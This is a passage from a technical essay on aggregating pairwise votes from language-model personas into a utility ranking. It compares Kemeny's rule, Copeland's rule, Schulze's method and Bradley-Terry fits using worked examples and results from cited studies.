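Any three outcomes meet this condition, but longer lists usually meet it only approximately. In a test on language models that judged other models' answers, with seven systems at a time, the two-dimensional part accounted for 89% of the variation in the log-odds. In the cases with a cyclic triad, CloseSort's shortfall from the best score was 44% smaller than the Borda count's. The weights could be a problem for personas, because log-odds become infinite when a panel is unanimous. One would have to limit them, and the method could affect the ranking.

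### Missing pairs and tied results

Kemeny's rule needs only the votes on each pair, so it still runs if some pairs have none, and those pairs add nothing to the score. But a missing pair can hide a cycle and determine how it is resolved. In the example, leaving out the votes between the rate rise and the carbon tax gives the ranking A, B, C. Leaving out those between the carbon tax and falling poverty gives B, C, A, and leaving out those between falling poverty and the rate rise gives C, A, B. Each ranking agrees with both remaining majorities, so the conflict is no longer visible. When more than four fifths of the pairs are missing, as in the assembly of Mazeika and colleagues, the ranking depends heavily on which pairs the researcher sampled.

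Several rankings can also share the highest score. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) therefore defines the rule as returning all of them. Phung and Hamel (2025) give an example with four voters and eight candidates in which optimal rankings put different candidates first. Software normally returns just one optimal ranking, so a researcher may not notice the others.

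Averaging the optimal rankings can produce a ranking that is not optimal. Suppose the three groups in the example had 40, 40 and 20 members. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A would each overturn one margin of 20 and tie for the best score. Averaging their positions gives B (falling poverty), A (the carbon tax), C (the rate rise), which overturns two margins of 20. It is better to report all the optimal rankings, or at least the pairs on which they differ, and to break the tie by a rule chosen before the vote.

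A utility target can also give two outcomes the same number, so the ranking could allow ties too. If every persona has a strict preference on every pair, some strict ranking always does at least as well as any ranking with ties. Ties can help when personas can be indifferent, for instance because their answers depend on the order of the options. Kawashima and Sukegawa study a version of Kemeny's rule that penalizes a tie between two outcomes half as much as a reversal. For two outcomes considered alone, a tie is best if the number of indifferent personas exceeds the margin. They prove that if this holds for every pair in a group linked by cycles (counting such near-equal pairs as linked both ways), every optimal ranking ties the whole group.

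### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, also uses the margins. It goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts falling poverty over the rate rise (margin 50) and the carbon tax over falling poverty (30), then rejects the rate rise over the carbon tax (20). The resulting ranking is the carbon tax first, falling poverty second and the rate rise third.

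Schulze's method compares chains of majorities, where a chain is as strong as its smallest margin. The chain from the carbon tax through falling poverty to the rate rise has a strength of 30. The rate rise beats the carbon tax directly, but with a strength of only 20, so the carbon tax ranks higher. Comparing the other two pairs in the same way again gives the order carbon tax (A), falling poverty (B), rate rise (C).

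In *p-Orderings* (2025), Aazami and Bray show that Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs belong to the same family of methods. Each method raises the margins that a ranking overturns to a power p, adds them up, and chooses the ranking with the smallest sum. Kemeny's rule is the case p = 1. As p approaches zero, only the number of overturned majorities counts, which in the example leaves the three-way tie from the first section. If all margins are different and p is large enough, the method becomes ranked pairs, because a larger margin then outweighs all the smaller ones combined.

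This difference matters if a list contains near-duplicates. Suppose a researcher adds a fourth outcome C′, a slightly larger rate rise, and every persona places it directly below C. The ranking A, B, C, C′ now overturns two margins of 20, for a total of 40. The ranking B, C, C′, A overturns only the carbon tax's margin of 30 over falling poverty. Adding the near-duplicate therefore moves the carbon tax from first place to last under Kemeny's rule, while ranked pairs and Schulze's method keep it first. Lists with hundreds of outcomes could easily contain such duplicates, so a researcher who uses Kemeny's rule should merge them before the vote.

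Schulze's method is already used with language models in the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. The machine drafts statements that a group of people might agree on. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, a model predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts, and Schulze's method picks one. The actual members then rank four such winners, and Schulze's method picks the final statement.

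Chooi and colleagues object that the method lets a slight majority override a minority. They are also unconvinced by its immunity to duplicates. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins even if only a slight majority prefers it.

They tested several methods on 100 personas that ranked 100 statements per topic. Their measure is based on which statements a minority could justifiably veto, and lower values are better. On abortion, Schulze's method averaged 0.011, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.087 for choosing the statement with the most first places, and 0.0008 for a method designed around vetoes. Kemeny's rule also follows every majority when there is no cycle, so the objection applies to it as well. But these tests were for choosing one statement that everyone can accept, whereas a utility target has to rank all outcomes,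 including unpopular ones.

### Kemeny rankings of kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) applied Kemeny's rule to choices by language models. The models chose between eight hypothetical patients, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). Each of nine models went through all 28 pairs 30 times, choosing who should get a kidney in each, so the votes on a pair came from repeated runs of one model rather than from personas.

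Kemeny's rule and win rate, the share of all comparisons that a patient won, gave identical rankings of the patients for six of the nine models. The rankings differed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The accompanying text names Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two rankings printed for Gemini 1.5 Pro are the same.) Every model had the same Condorcet winner, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks.

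The Kemeny rankings differed only slightly from the win-rate rankings, but the differences changed how one would describe the models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's win-rate ranking placed the healthy young heavy drinker above the old light drinker with a history of cancer. Kemeny's rule swapped the two, which put all four light drinkers above all four heavy drinkers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kemeny's rule put all the young patients above all the old ones.

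The Gemini case also shows that win rates and Kemeny's rule can disagree without a cycle. The healthy old light drinker had a win rate of 58%, and the young heavy drinker with a history of cancer had 42%, but Kemeny's rule placed the young patient directly above the old one. In a Kemeny ranking, each option beats or ties with the one just below it, since otherwise swapping the two would improve the score. Gemini must therefore have chosen the young patient in at least half of the direct comparisons between the two. Win rates also depend on how clearly each patient won or lost against the other six.

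### From a ranking to utilities

A Kemeny ranking determines the order of the utilities but not the gaps between them. The gaps matter for gambles, as explained in the first section, and they also matter if the trained model should choose one outcome over another with a specific probability.

The simplest choice is to space the utilities equally, such as 2 for the carbon tax, 1 for falling poverty and 0 for the rate rise. These gaps imply strengths of preference that nobody voted on. A model with these utilities would be indifferent between falling poverty for certain and a coin toss between the carbon tax and the rate rise. If one reads the gaps as log-odds, the model would also choose the carbon tax over the rate rise 88% of the time, although only 40% of the panel did.

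Another option is to estimate the gaps from the pair shares. One can fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores, and require the scores to follow the Kemeny order. In the example, the fit without this requirement would put falling poverty first, because it has the most votes in total. The requirement forbids that, and the closest permitted solution gives the carbon tax and falling poverty the same score. Together they won 40 + 75 = 115 of their 200 votes against the rate rise, so the gap to the rate rise is

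log(0.575/0.425) ≈ 0.30

If the scores sum to zero, the carbon tax and falling poverty get about 0.10 each and the rate rise gets about −0.20. The target now predicts an even split between the carbon tax and falling poverty, although 65 of 100 personas favour the carbon tax and the Kemeny ranking places it higher. It also predicts that 57.5% favour the carbon tax over the rate rise, but the true share is 40%.

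This happens in other cases too. If all pairs have the same number of votes, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ranks outcomes by their total votes. Whenever that order differs from Kemeny's, the constrained fit gives at least two neighbouring outcomes the same score. For example, it would give the same score to the two patients that Claude 3.5 Haiku's rankings place in opposite orders. One could require a minimum gap between neighbours, but its size would be as arbitrary as equal spacing.

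To measure intensities, the researcher would need extra queries, such as asking each persona to choose between falling poverty for certain and a coin toss between the other two outcomes. The researcher would still have to decide how to compare the strength of one persona's preferences with another's.

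## Resolving cycles with Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule gives an outcome one point for every outcome it beats by majority and half a point for every tie, then ranks outcomes by their points. It ignores the margin of each win. The mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed the rule in a lecture in 1951, and chess tournaments score players the same way.

If there are no cycles or ties, the scores of n outcomes run from n − 1 down to 0, and Copeland's rule returns the majority ranking. In the running example, each outcome beats one other and gets one point. All three tie, so the rule leaves the cycle unresolved, whereas Kemeny's rule ranks them A, B, C.

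If the rate rise and the carbon tax had tied 50 to 50, each would have received half a point for the tie, giving the carbon tax 1.5 points in total, falling poverty 1 and the rate rise 0.5. Ramon Llull's version of the rule, from 1299, gave both sides of a tie a full point, which would leave falling poverty and the rate rise level with 1 point each.

### Adding a fourth outcome

Outcomes outside the cycle can separate those inside it. Suppose the researcher adds outcome E, "A permanent research base opens on the Moon", and the 100 personas place it like this:

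| Personas | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, E, C |
| 11 | B, E, C, A |
| 24 | B, C, E, A |
| 25 | C, A, B, E |

The votes on the original three pairs stay the same. The carbon tax beats the Moon base 65 to 35, falling poverty beats it 100 to 0, and the Moon base beats the rate rise 51 to 49.

| Outcome | Beats | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax (A) | B, E | 2 |
| Falling poverty (B) | C, E | 2 |
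| Rate rise (C) | A | 1 |
| Moon base (E) | C | 1 |

The rate rise now ranks below the other two, although no persona changed its preferences among the original three. If the new outcome had beaten only the carbon tax, the carbon tax would have fallen below the others instead. The order of the original three therefore depends on which other outcomes the researcher includes.

The carbon tax beats the Moon base, which beats the rate rise, which beats the carbon tax. Any other outcome that beats all three, or loses to all three, affects their Copeland scores equally. If no pairs are tied, only an outcome that beats some of the three and loses to others can separate them, and that outcome must also be part of a cycle.

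If no pairs are tied, some outcomes in a group linked by cycles will always share a score. In a group of k outcomes, each one beats at least one other member and loses to at least one, so it has between 1 and k − 2 wins within the group. That leaves only k − 2 possible scores for k outcomes. With three or four outcomes and no Condorcet winner, there is always a tie for first place. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Copeland winners are often not unique, and suggests randomising instead. That could work for a model that has to pick one response, but it doesn't give each outcome a number.

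The direct majority can break a tie between two outcomes. In the example with the Moon base, this gives the ranking A, B, E, C. Direct majorities can't break the original three-way tie, because the majorities among those three outcomes form a cycle. Breaking that tie by total votes would put falling poverty first.

### The Smith set

The Smith set is the smallest group of outcomes whose members all beat every outcome outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that outcome. In the running example it contains all three outcomes, and in the Moon base example it contains all four. If no pairs are tied, the Smith set is the top group when the list is divided into groups linked by cycles, as in the third section.

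Copeland's winners always lie in the Smith set. Suppose s of the n outcomes are in it:

1. Each member beats all n − s outcomes outside, so it has at least n − s points.
2. An outcome outside loses to all s members. It can only get points from the other n − s − 1 outcomes outside, so it has at most n − s − 1 points.

Every member therefore scores at least one point more than every outcome outside the group. If no pair is tied, the same argument applies to each lower group in turn, so Copeland's rule never reverses a majority preference between outcomes in different groups.

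This guarantee is weak when one group covers most of the list. In the third section's example, the last of 40 outcomes narrowly beats the first, so the Smith set is the whole list. The Copeland scores still preserve most of the order. The first two outcomes tie with 38 points, the last two tie with 1, and the other 36 keep their places.

### What ignoring the margins costs

In the example with the Moon base, falling poverty gets one point for a unanimous win, and the Moon base also gets one point for winning by 51 to 49. If two of the 11 personas who rank the outcomes B, E, C, A swapped the Moon base and the rate rise, the rate rise would win that pair by 51 to 49. It would then have two points and the Moon base none, which would move the rate rise from joint last to joint first. Under Kemeny's rule, the same change would only swap the last two places, from A, B, E, C to A, B, C, E.

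Near-duplicate outcomes can also distort the ranking. If the researcher adds C′, the slightly larger rate rise from the previous section, to the original three outcomes, falling poverty and the original rate rise each get two points, while the carbon tax and C′ each get one, so the carbon tax drops from joint first to joint last.

Ignoring margins still has some merit when the voters are personas, because their majorities can be far more lopsided than people's. If a model exaggerates every majority but gets the winner of each pair right, the Copeland scores do not change. But in the comparison by Jang and colleagues, the majority of personas agreed with the majority of people surveyed on only five of the eight questions, so the winners weren't reliable either.

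### When votes are missing

If the panel has voted on only some of the pairs, an outcome that appears in more of them can collect more points. A simple correction is to use each outcome's win rate, which here means the share of its polled pairs that it won by majority, counting each tie as half a win. The kidney study calculated win rates from individual comparisons instead.

If each outcome's opponents are a random sample of the list, its win rate is right on average but can still be imprecise. In the simulated citizen assembly, each outcome appeared in about 68 questions. Even if these were all different pairs and every majority was correct, the win rate of an outcome that would beat half of its 372 possible opponents would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, or about 20 places in a ranking without cycles.

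Win rates are misleading when opponents differ in strength. If each of 40 outcomes beats every outcome ranked below it, the tenth still has a win rate of 0% when the panel compares it only with the nine above it, and the thirtieth has 100% when the panel compares it only with the ten below it. Choosing pairs of similar utility, as Mazeika and colleagues do for single models, also makes win rates a poor guide to rank, because most outcomes then face opponents just above and just below them and win about half of their pairs, whatever their position.

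Win rates also don't show a cycle when the votes on one of its pairs are missing. Without the votes between the rate rise and the carbon tax, the win rates are 100% for the carbon tax, 50% for falling poverty and 0% for the rate rise.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) suggests filling such gaps by fitting a scoring function to each voter's answers and using it to infer that voter's full ranking. This could work for a fixed panel with many votes per persona, but not for the assembly, where each persona answered only one question.

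### Are Copeland scores utilities?

Dividing an outcome's Copeland score by n − 1 gives the share of the other outcomes it beats, with ties counting as half. This share describes the outcome's position on the list, not how strongly the panel likes it. Adding ten outcomes between two others in a ranking widens the gap between the original two outcomes' Copeland scores by ten, even if the panel's opinion of those two stays the same.

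Without cycles or ties, Copeland scores are equally spaced, which is as arbitrary as it is for a Kemeny ranking. Read as log-odds, the scores would imply that a model chooses an outcome over one ten places below it more than 99.99% of the time, even if the panel had split 51 to 49 on that pair.

It is safer to treat the scores as a ranking with ties and estimate the gaps separately. Tying all three outcomes in the running example would avoid favouring one arbitrarily, but it would ignore even the 75 to 25 majority for falling poverty over the rate rise.

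### When scores must follow features

So far, every outcome could have any score. Scoring outcomes that the panel never saw requires a function that computes a score from a description of the outcome. A common choice is a linear score, which represents each description as a list of numbers, called features, and takes a weighted sum of them. A linear score may be unable to produce some rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three options whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but not in any of the other four orders.

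Ge and colleagues prove that fitting linear scores by Bradley-Terry can violate two basic conditions, even when every voter's own ranking follows a linear score:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers x to y, x gets the higher score.
- **Majority order:** if the majorities form a ranking that a linear score can produce, the fit returns it.

Their counterexample has three options and a near-copy of each. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the published proof contains an incorrect parameter value but can be corrected. With corrected numbers, the features are:

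| Option | Features | Near-copy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 1 | X′ | 1.99, 1 |
| Y | 1, 1 | Y′ | 0.99, 1 |
| Z | 0, 0 | Z′ | −0.01, 0.02 |

For 60% of the voters, the value of an option is the sum of its features. The other 40% want the first feature to be as low as possible and don't care about the second. Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, and the majority ranking is X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z.

If the near-copies were identical to the originals, the best Bradley-Terry weights would be about 0.27 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The small differences barely change these weights, so Z′ scores slightly below Z. The fit therefore reverses a unanimous preference. It also violates majority order, because a linear score can produce the majority ranking.

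*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. Because the two groups disagree on most pairs, large score gaps in either direction worsen the fit, which keeps the weights small. The limited weight then goes mainly to separating options that are far apart, such as X and Z, at the expense of tiny differences such as the one between Z and Z′. An explicit limit on the weights' size can cause the same failure with only one voter.

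More flexible scoring functions don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks with bounded weights. For linear scores, unanimity holds under suitable assumptions if the differences between compared options are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions, but majority order can still fail. Real lists of outcomes are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

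### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues propose a version of Copeland's rule for linear scores, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity):

1. Consider only rankings that some linear score can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Give first place to the outcome with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking.
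3. Keep that choice and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the list.

The rule satisfies both unanimity and majority order. The unanimity requirement in step 1 is essential because Ge and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the majority winners can guarantee unanimity with linear scores. Like Copeland's rule without this requirement, choosing the best linear ranking by Kemeny's score can violate unanimity.

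Each test of whether an outcome can take the next place is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A list of 40 outcomes needs at most 820 of these tests. The rule also needs a linear score that respects all the unanimous preferences at once, which is a harder requirement to meet. Without one, Nasipuri and colleagues note, the rule can't fill even the first place and returns nothing. Ge and colleagues ensure that such a score exists by assuming that each voter's ranking follows a linear score, but personas' rankings may not.

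Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compared the two methods on the six options above. The simulated voters' answers contained some noise, and the number of comparisons per pair ranged from 5 to 2,000, with 30 runs at each size. The results at 2,000 comparisons were:

| | Bradley-Terry | Leximax Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that violate unanimity | 100% | 0% |
| Runs that violate majority order | 100% | 0% |
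| Option most often in first place | X | X |
| Value of the top option to the worse-off group | −2 | −2 |

Bradley-Terry's violation rates rose with more data. Leximax Copeland never violated unanimity, which it enforces directly, and it followed the majority order in every run with at least 100 comparisons per pair. But both methods ranked X first, the option that the 40% group likes least. The options were constructed to make Bradley-Terry fail, so the simulation does not measure how common such failures are.

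Nasipuri and colleagues used real votes from the Habermas machine, where people in groups of five each ranked four statements. They sampled 500 groups at a time and fitted scores that were linear in 768 features of the text. Bradley-Terry reversed 17.5% of all majority preferences, including unanimous ones, and 2.2% of the unanimous ones alone. Their own method, designed to minimise such reversals, reversed 1.4% and 0.4%. These percentages are for the votes used in the fit, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements.

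Their method also adds a small correction to each outcome's linear score. These corrections make the scores satisfy unanimity and follow the majority order whenever there is one. If there is a cycle, the method first drops enough majorities to break it. It can do this by ranking outcomes by their number of losses. Without ties, this ranking is the Copeland order, and it overturns at most five times as many majorities as necessary. A new outcome has no correction, so its score is only the linear part.

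### What still fails with free scores

A Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity if each outcome has its own free score and every pair has the same number of votes. The fit then ranks outcomes by total votes, and if every consistent persona prefers x to y, x gets at least as many votes as y against every other outcome. Copeland's rule also respects unanimity, because x beats y and every outcome that y beats.

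Bradley-Terry can contradict the majority order even when there is no cycle. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. But Bradley-Terry puts red first, because red gets seven votes across all pairs, while blue gets six and green two. Copeland's rule gives blue two points, red one and green none, which matches the majority order.

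A researcher can also get the Copeland order from a Bradley-Terry fit by replacing each pair's vote share with 1 for a majority win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. Each outcome's total is then its Copeland score. Nasipuri and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2025) with such a method. If the majorities contain no cycle, the fitted scores grow without limit, so the researcher has to restrict their size, and the gaps between them then depend partly on that restriction.

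Even a linear scoring function can often score each outcome freely. Nasipuri and colleagues show that linear scores can produce any ranking if there are at most as many outcomes as features plus one, and no outcome's features are redundant given those of the others. With 768 features, a list of 500 outcomes would normally meet both conditions. Failures specific to linear scores should then arise mainly when training limits the size of the weights, or when the target has to cover outcomes that no persona has seen.

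## Resolving cycles with a random-utility fit

Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule rank the outcomes but don't measure the gaps between them. A random-utility fit estimates a score for each outcome directly. It treats each vote as a noisy comparison of two underlying scores and finds the scores that make the panel's votes most likely. This makes it the most convenient of the three methods, but in the running example its scores contradict two of the three majorities.

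### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models

Suppose that each outcome x has a score s(x), and that a persona comparing x with y adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher total. The shape of the noise determines how often it picks x. The Bradley-Terry model assumes Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve, which gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73% and a gap of 2 to 88%. The Thurstonian model assumes normal noise instead, which gives the formula from the third section:

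P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Some versions use one noise variance σ² for all outcomes, while Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate one for each.

Either way, the fit maximises the log-likelihood of the votes,

Σ n(x, y) × log P(x over y), summed over both orders of every pair

where n(x, y) is again the number of votes for x over y. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, this is also the usual way to train a reward model on human comparisons, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Only the gaps between scores matter, so one can require the scores to sum to zero. If one group of outcomes wins every vote against the rest, the best gap between them is infinite, and a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite. With votes as lopsided as those of personas often are, the penalty will sometimes be necessary.

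### Why the predictions can't form a cycle

In the Bradley-Terry model, P(x over y) is above one half exactly when s(x) is greater than s(y). A cycle would need s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) all to be positive, but these differences add up to zero, so the model can't produce one. The same argument works for the Thurstonian model, because dividing by a positive square root doesn't change the sign of a difference.

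If the predictions depend only on the distance between two outcomes, as in Bradley-Terry, they also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that this holds because the distance from the first outcome to the third is at least as long as either step between them.

These guarantees depend on the noise. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a random-utility model can't produce cycles if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every outcome. Independent, symmetric noise also rules out cycles, even if some outcomes are noisier than others, which covers the version Mazeika and colleagues use.

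Independent noise of other shapes can produce a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with these faces:

- First: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- Second: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- Third: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- Fourth: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Each of the first three dice beats the next with probability two thirds, and the fourth beats the first with the same probability. If each outcome's utility is the roll of its own die, the utilities are independent, but the pairwise preferences still cycle.

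Correlated noise can do the same, as in the panel of 100. Suppose each persona gives its favourite outcome a utility of 2, the next 1 and the last 0. For a persona drawn at random, the utilities of A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) with probability 40%, (0, 2, 1) with probability 35% and (1, 0, 2) with probability 25%. A's utility is higher than B's 65% of the time, B's is higher than C's 75% of the time, and C's is higher than A's 60% of the time. A random-utility model can therefore describe this panel perfectly, including the cycle. The usual fits remove the cycle because they assume that a persona's noise on one outcome is unrelated to its noise on another.

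A model that allows cycles is harder to fit because, as Makhijani and Ugander prove, its log-likelihood can't be concave, so a search may stop at a local maximum. This is easy to show when each vote share depends only on the difference between two outcomes' parameters. The three differences around a cycle average to zero, and a difference of zero gives a 50% share. If the logarithm of the share were concave, 50% would have to be at least the geometric mean of the three shares, which is impossible when all three are above 50%.

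One proposed model gives each outcome several scores, and the outcome that scores higher on most of them wins the comparison. With three scores per outcome, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise vote shares among three outcomes. But this describes the cycle without resolving it, and a utility target still needs one number per outcome.

### The fit to the example

The Bradley-Terry scores for the running example are about 0.13 for falling poverty, 0.07 for the carbon tax and −0.20 for the rate rise.

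| Pair | Share in the panel | Fitted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax (A) over falling poverty (B) | 65% | 48% | 17 points |
| Falling poverty (B) over rate rise (C) | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Rate rise (C) over carbon tax (A) | 60% | 43% | 17 points |

The fit ranks falling poverty (B) first, the carbon tax (A) second and the rate rise (C) third. This reverses two majority preferences, the one for the carbon tax over falling poverty and the one for the rate rise over the carbon tax. Kemeny's rule reverses only the second. A Thurstonian fit with equal variances gives nearly the same shares.

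The scores also explain very little. Predicting 50% on every pair gives a log-likelihood of −207.9, and the fitted scores raise this only to −205.6. Using the panel's actual shares as predictions gives −188.3, so the fit achieves about 12% of the possible improvement.

### Why total votes decide the order

At the best fit, a small change in any score makes no difference to the log-likelihood. For the Bradley-Terry model with N votes on every pair, this means that

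total votes for x = Σ N × P(x over y), summed over all other outcomes y

Each outcome's predicted vote total equals its actual total. For example, falling poverty received 35 + 75 = 110 votes, and the fit predicts 52 + 58 = 110.

An outcome with more votes therefore has a higher score, because an outcome's predicted total against a fixed set of opponents rises with its score. (To give every outcome the same opponents, the comparison also counts half the votes from an imaginary contest between each outcome and itself.) The scores thus rank the outcomes in the same order as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo and say that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

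The result holds only when every pair receives the same number of votes and each outcome's score is fitted freely. It may not hold when the scores are constrained to be a function of the outcomes' features, as the previous section showed. The Thurstonian model's ranking is not guaranteed to match the ranking by total votes, although the two will usually be similar when the variances are equal.

Bradley-Terry scores therefore depend only on the totals, not on who beat whom. Another panel could split 48 to 52, 58 to 42 and 43 to 57 on the three pairs. Its majorities would rank the outcomes B, A, C, with no cycle, but its scores would be almost exactly the same as the cyclic panel's.

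Borda's order can differ from Kemeny's in any way that satisfies two constraints. Kemeny's first choice always has a higher Borda count than Kemeny's last choice, and Kemeny's rule always places Borda's first choice above Borda's last choice. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) cites a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin for both constraints. In the example, both orders place the carbon tax and falling poverty above the rate rise.

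Near-duplicate outcomes also distort the fit. If the researcher adds C′, the slightly larger rate rise from the earlier sections, the original rate rise gains 100 votes from its comparison with C′. The totals become 185 for falling poverty, 185 for the original rate rise, 145 for the carbon tax and 85 for C′. The original rate rise moves from last place to joint first without gaining any votes against the carbon tax or falling poverty.

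Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to outcomes with close neighbours. The correction's guarantee assumes that people split almost evenly between near-duplicates. Here they don't, and giving C and C′ half weight each still leaves C tied with falling poverty. As with Kemeny's rule, merging C and C′ before the vote is safer.

### The score part and the cyclic part

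The same equation makes the three misfits equal, at 17 points each, and in the same direction around the cycle. If the carbon tax does 17 points better against falling poverty than the fit predicts, it must do 17 points worse against the rate rise for its total to match the fit. The rate rise then does 17 points better than predicted against the carbon tax, so it must do 17 points worse against falling poverty.

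Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, turned this into a way to split any triad's margins into a cyclic part and a score part. He adds the three margins in one direction around the triad and calls the sum the spin. The cyclic part of each pair's margin is a third of the spin. The score part is the remainder, which equals two thirds of the difference between the two outcomes' Borda points, where an outcome's points are the number of times it is ranked first minus the number of times it is ranked last.

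In the example, the spin is 30 + 50 + 20 = 100. The carbon tax has 5 Borda points, falling poverty has 10, and the rate rise has −15.

| Pair | Margin | Cyclic part | Score part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax (A) over falling poverty (B) | 30 | 33.3 | −3.3 |
| Falling poverty (B) over rate rise (C) | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Rate rise (C) over carbon tax (A) | 20 | 33.3 | −13.3 |

In a panel of 100, a cyclic part of 33.3 votes changes the vote share by about 17 percentage points, which is the misfit of the Bradley-Terry scores. The majorities cycle because the cyclic part is larger in size than either negative score part. If the rate rise had trailed the carbon tax by more than 33.3 votes in the score part, the carbon tax would have won that pair and there would be no cycle.

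Even a single consistent voter's ranking has a cyclic part. A persona who ranks the outcomes A, B, C has margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for C over A, which sum to a spin of 1. Zwicker describes the score part of each vote as a mask that hides a cycle. Three of the six possible rankings have a spin of 1, and their reverses have a spin of −1. All 100 personas in the example hold rankings with a spin of 1, so their cyclic parts add up to the maximum while most of their score parts cancel.

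Jiang and colleagues extend the decomposition to lists of any length. If every pair has the same number of votes, an outcome's score is the sum of its margins over all other outcomes, divided by n, the number of outcomes. The cyclic part of a pair's margin is then the sum of the spins of all triads that contain the pair, also divided by n. They call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the example, the cyclic part makes up 88% of the sum of squared margins. They argue that when the cyclic part is this large, there is no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles.

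Unlike a Kemeny ranking, the scores need only an ordinary least-squares calculation, which is easy for hundreds of outcomes. The decomposition can also show which parts of a ranking are reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose preferences are cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. The ranking of the two groups is then reliable, even though the order within each group means little.

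The percentage needs a baseline because margins can't exceed the number of personas. If all 100 personas rank the outcomes A, B, C, the margins are 100, 100 and −100. The spin is again 100, and the cyclic part is 11% of the sum of squares despite the unanimous vote. With 40 outcomes, it is 32%. Since personas often vote almost unanimously, a researcher could easily mistake this effect for real cycles.

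Jiang and colleagues list log-odds as one of the alternatives to margins. Using log-odds removes the problem for votes that follow a Bradley-Terry model, because the log-odds of A over B and of B over C then add up exactly to the log-odds of A over C. In the running example, the cyclic part is still 86% of the sum of squares with log-odds. Unanimous pairs again need a cap, or a fraction of a vote added to both sides.

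### When some pairs get more votes

When the votes contain a cycle, uneven sampling can determine the order of the scores. The fit minimises its total error over all votes, so it matches pairs with many votes more closely. In a triad, a pair with three times as many votes as another has a third of the misfit. If the votes followed a Bradley-Terry model, uneven sampling would make some scores less precise but would not systematically change their order.

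The following table keeps the example's pair shares at 65%, 75% and 60% and changes only the number of votes on each pair.

| Votes on A–B, B–C, C–A | Fitted A over B | Fitted B over C | Fitted C over A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 48% | 58% | 43% | B, A, C |
| 300, 100, 100 | 58% | 54% | 39% | A, B, C |
| 100, 100, 300 | 44% | 54% | 53% | B, C, A |
| 400, 100, 400 | 57% | 42% | 52% | C, A, B |

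Any of the three outcomes can come first, even though the panel's opinions are the same in every row. Having a fixed panel vote equally often on all pairs avoids this. Weighting the pairs equally after the vote also avoids it, provided every pair has some votes.

Weights can't make up for missing pairs, which are common when the researcher selects pairs actively. In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues begin with a random set of pairs and fit a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then look for new pairs of outcomes that have close estimated means and have appeared in few comparisons, query some of these pairs, refit the model and repeat. They report higher accuracy than with the same number of random pairs. That is plausible for single models with few cycles, because comparing a kayak with an asteroid impact would tell the researchers almost nothing.

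When there is a cycle, the method can skip the pair that would reveal it. Suppose the first round compares the carbon tax with falling poverty, and falling poverty with the rate rise. A Bradley-Terry fit matches both shares exactly and predicts that 85% prefer the carbon tax to the rate rise, but only 40% of the panel does. The predicted gap is the widest of the three, so the procedure would select this pair last. This happens whichever two pairs come first, because two consecutive majorities always lead the fit to predict a wide gap for the remaining pair.

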